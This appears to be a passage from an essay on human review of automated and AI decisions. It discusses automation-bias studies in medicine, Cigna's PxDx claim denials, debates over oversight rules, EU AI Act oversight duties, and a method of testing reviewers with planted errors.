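The clinicians made 290 errors in 8,000 readings with the AI's help. In 132 of these errors (45.5%), a clinician who had been right alone accepted the AI's wrong answer. This happened about a quarter of the time when the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right alone. But the AI also corrected 833 mistakes. None of the clinicians interviewed afterwards believed that the AI had misled them, so an organisation can't detect automation bias by asking its reviewers.

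These clinicians had advantages that many reviewers lack. They saw the scan and the patient's history, knew how confident the AI was, and had seen examples of its mistakes beforehand. The experiment can't separate the effects of these advantages, but together they let the clinicians catch most of the AI's errors.

Reviewers do much worse when they trust a system that is often wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Radiologists would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong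 30% of the time, so the study is better evidence of how far people can be misled than of how often it happens.

Human involvement can also make decisions less accurate than a good system would make alone. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who could consult a language model scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. However, the physicians with access to the model had to decide for themselves what to ask it, rather than review a finished diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later trial that found a modest improvement, and work suggesting that training in AI use increases the benefit.

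*Humanwashing* reports on a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. This doesn't mean that people do worse with AI than without it. The losses came in decision tasks. Where people were better than the AI, the combination tended to outperform both, but where the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse. The knee experiment is an exception to this pattern.

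Showing reviewers the reasons for an AI's recommendation doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The harder a recommendation is to check, the more readily people defer to it. Simple warnings look more promising. Vicente and Matute (2026) found in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* that they reduce how much of an AI's bias people adopt.

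### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. These rules assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which he says the evidence does not support. An agency can then cite the human check to justify a system it could not otherwise defend, and blame the reviewer if the system harms someone. *Humanwashing* quotes him as saying that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

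At Cigna, a private company, denial letters carried the names of individual doctors, although executives had chosen the list of tests and decided how the doctors would work through the claims. A patient trying to find out who was responsible would have wrongly started with the doctor named in the letter.

The best reply to Green is that the flaws he has shown in nominal review are no reason to give up on real review. Baum and Laux argue that a person in the right position also needs the capacity, information and authority to act. The knee experiment shows that people with those advantages can improve on a fairly accurate system.

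That reply is convincing only if the organisation can prove that its reviewers have these advantages. An outsider can't tell a careful reviewer from one who clicks through 50 claims, because both leave a signature. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. This is reasonable, and it answers much of his own objection, because an agency that had to publish its reviewers' results could no longer use the reviewers to avoid responsibility.

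### The case for removing people

Orly Lobel, a law professor at the University of San Diego, argues that lawmakers should compare automated decisions with the human decisions they would replace, instead of assuming that a human in the loop makes a system safer. Where software does better, she thinks the law should allow, and sometimes require, organisations to remove people from the decision. A reviewer who overrules a more accurate system adds errors and delay, and may add prejudice.

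Fagan gives an economic reason to expect this in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026). Companies give managers discretion because circumstances change in ways nobody can specify in advance. When an owner can calculate the best decision beforehand, that discretion is worth less and a machine can apply the rule. Fagan expects full automation to become efficient in some areas, but notes that no company has yet eliminated managers' discretion.

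Van Terheyden's appeal supports Lobel in one respect, because it shows that a reviewer can examine a case and still get it wrong. A second Cigna doctor looked at his records and upheld the denial because they showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, which Van Terheyden could hardly have documented without a test. A doctor independent of Cigna overturned the decision seven months after the test.

Lobel's argument is strongest when an organisation can measure the outcome and an error does little harm. It is weaker when the software lacks a fact that only the affected person can supply, because better average accuracy doesn't help someone whose case the rules don't account for. The law can also treat approvals and refusals differently. Nobody asks Cigna to have doctors approve the 94% of claims that PxDx pays, and the California statute restricts only who may deny or modify care. An insurer could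 therefore automate approvals and have people decide refusals, although Denmark's tax refunds show that automatic approvals need good rules too.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for *high-risk* systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit, education and the courts. Under Article 14, the developer must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to:

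- understand what the system can and can't do
- stay alert to automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority, to monitor the system and to keep its logs. For face searches and similar identification systems, two people must normally independently confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for the police.

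The Act therefore requires more than a reviewer's sign-off. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites draft European Commission guidelines under which adding a reviewer who can't actually overturn a system's output does not take the system out of the high-risk category. But the paper notes that regulators can easily see only whether a company has appointed and trained a reviewer, which is weak evidence of the reviewer's ability. Articles 14 and 26 don't expressly require the deployer to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

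The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Even then, a system like PxDx would probably fall outside the Act, which is not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people. The General Data Protection Regulation, which already applies, does not exempt such software.

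### Five conditions for real review

The cases and experiments suggest five conditions for a review that can change the outcome.

| Condition | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Enough time | The average review is shorter than the time needed to open and read the file |
| Independent information | The reviewer sees only the system's score or summary |
| Authority to refuse | Disagreeing with the system requires a manager's approval, but agreeing doesn't |
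| No penalty for refusing | Targets reward only the number of cases completed |
| Measured override rates | Nobody knows how often reviewers disagree with the system, or how often they are right |

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar list from earlier research, in which overseers need the power to intervene, enough knowledge, control over their own actions (which exhaustion can take away) and the motivation to do the job properly. Green's objection makes measurement necessary too.

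To spend two minutes on each of the 300,000 claims, Cigna would have needed 10,000 hours of doctors' time, or about 30 doctors working full time for the two months. Muney was right when he told ProPublica that reviewing every denial would mean hiring many more doctors. But if a doctor's time costs $150 an hour, a two-minute review costs $5, which is little compared with a test that costs a few hundred dollars. A fast review isn't necessarily nominal, though. The clinicians in the knee experiment averaged 9.4 seconds per scan with the AI's help.

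**Independent information.** A reviewer who has only the software's inputs can check its calculations but is unlikely to notice relevant facts that those inputs left out. Van Terheyden's file contained a diagnosis, but PxDx compared only codes. It also helps if reviewers form their own opinion before they see the software's result. Wang and colleagues propose hiding the AI's diagnosis in the range where it misleads people more often than it corrects them. They estimate from their data that this would cut automation bias by 41.7%, but have not tested it on clinicians.

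**Authority.** The Amsterdam court that called Uber's reviews symbolic noted that the company had not shown how much its reviewers could influence the outcome. Reviewers also need to know when to use their authority. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* observes that organisations often give them no clear guidance on when to override a system or how to consider additional information.

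Human review is more useful when reviewers face no penalty for checking cases carefully or rejecting the system's decisions. According to ProPublica, Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Cigna says its doctors have no incentive to deny claims. But even without a bonus for denials, a doctor who opened every file would have looked slow on that scorecard. Extra work can also be a small penalty. If accepting the system's decision takes one click and rejecting it takes a written report, tired reviewers will accept more decisions.

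An organisation can use limited review time better by directing reviewers to the cases most likely to be wrong. In workshops, Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline marks. The workshops were small, and the researchers recorded participants' impressions, not how many errors they found.

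### Testing reviewers with known errors

An override rate is hard to interpret on its own. If reviewers overrule a system in 1% of cases, the system may be excellent or the reviewers may be inattentive. An organisation can tell the difference by secretly adding cases it already knows the right answer to. Airport security does this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

Suppose an insurer's software proposes to deny 10,000 claims a month. The insurer mixes in 100 invented claims that the policy plainly covers but the software proposes to deny.

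- The reviewers catch 60 of the 100 planted errors, so their detection rate is 60%.
- They also find 90 real errors among the genuine claims.
- If they catch real errors at the same rate, there were about 90 ÷ 0.6 = 150 real errors.
- About 60 patients therefore received a wrong denial despite the review.

With 100 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%, so the number of wrong denials might be between about 40 and 90. If the test had only ten planted errors and the reviewer caught six, the true rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

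The estimate also depends on how realistic the planted errors are, because obvious mistakes would make the reviewers look better than they are. The insurer should base the invented claims on real errors, such as denials that patients later overturned, and include some that doctors can catch only by opening the patient's file. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) used a task that organisations could adapt. Its 2,784 participants compared each figure that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports with the original table, then accepted or flagged it.

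A reviewer who overturned every denial would catch all the planted errors, so the insurer also has to count how often reviewers overturn correct decisions. It should keep planted errors rare, because reviewers who expect many will look harder than usual. It should also run the test after the system has performed well for a long time, since the mammogram study showed that trust in a system can impair experienced readers' judgment.

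The software has to remove invented test claims after the reviewer decides, so that they don't lead to real payments or letters. Reviewers should know that they will be tested, but not when. If managers use the results to punish individuals, reviewers may start flagging everything to protect themselves. Poor results are more often caused by the organisation giving reviewers too little time or information than by individual fault.

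Good test results can help in court because they are direct evidence that the review works. But an opponent may also obtain bad results, and an insurer that measured a 10% detection rate and changed nothing would be in a worse position than one that had never tested. This risk is a reason to act on bad results, though some lawyers will prefer to avoid it by not testing.

### Before, soon after or by sample

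No organisation can review every decision before acting on it. Whether a decision can wait for review depends on how urgent it is and whether the organisation can later undo the harm.

| Decision | Suitable review | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arresting a suspect over an old fraud, or dismissing an employee | Before the decision takes effect | The harm is hard to undo and a short delay usually costs little |
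| Isolating an office laptop during a suspected attack | Within minutes or hours, by someone who can reverse it | Waiting is risky, but reconnecting the laptop is easy |
| Paying a small, routine claim | Audit of a random sample | Each error is cheap, and the total matters most |
| Emergency braking in a car | Limits that people set and test in advance | Nobody can intervene in time, and the harm may be permanent |

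Patients can appeal Cigna's PxDx denials and doctors can resubmit the claims, but Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal. At that rate, 285,000 of 300,000 denials would stand without an appeal, whether or not they were right. An organisation should therefore check how many wrong decisions people actually get reversed, and how long this takes.

Cigna's denials weren't urgent, since the patients had already had their tests. Cigna could have held each day's denials overnight while doctors read the files. Baum and Laux count such a check as real-time oversight with a delay, because the reviewer can still change the decision before it takes effect. The check would not have slowed the automatic payments.

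Review soon after an automated decision needs a deadline and someone on duty. Otherwise, a block that would have been brief and harmless can last a whole weekend. Acting first and reviewing afterwards is reasonable only if mistakes are rare or do little harm, as the arithmetic for security alerts showed.

Sampled audits cost the least and measure the system's accuracy best, but they do little for people outside the sample. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen denials and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. Among 300,000 denials, up to 3,000 could still be wrong. When an audit finds an error, the organisation has to look for earlier cases like it, or only future customers will benefit. This is easy with fixed rules. An insurer that discovers a diagnosis missing from its list can search for every claim it denied under that code and pay them all without waiting for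 an appeal.
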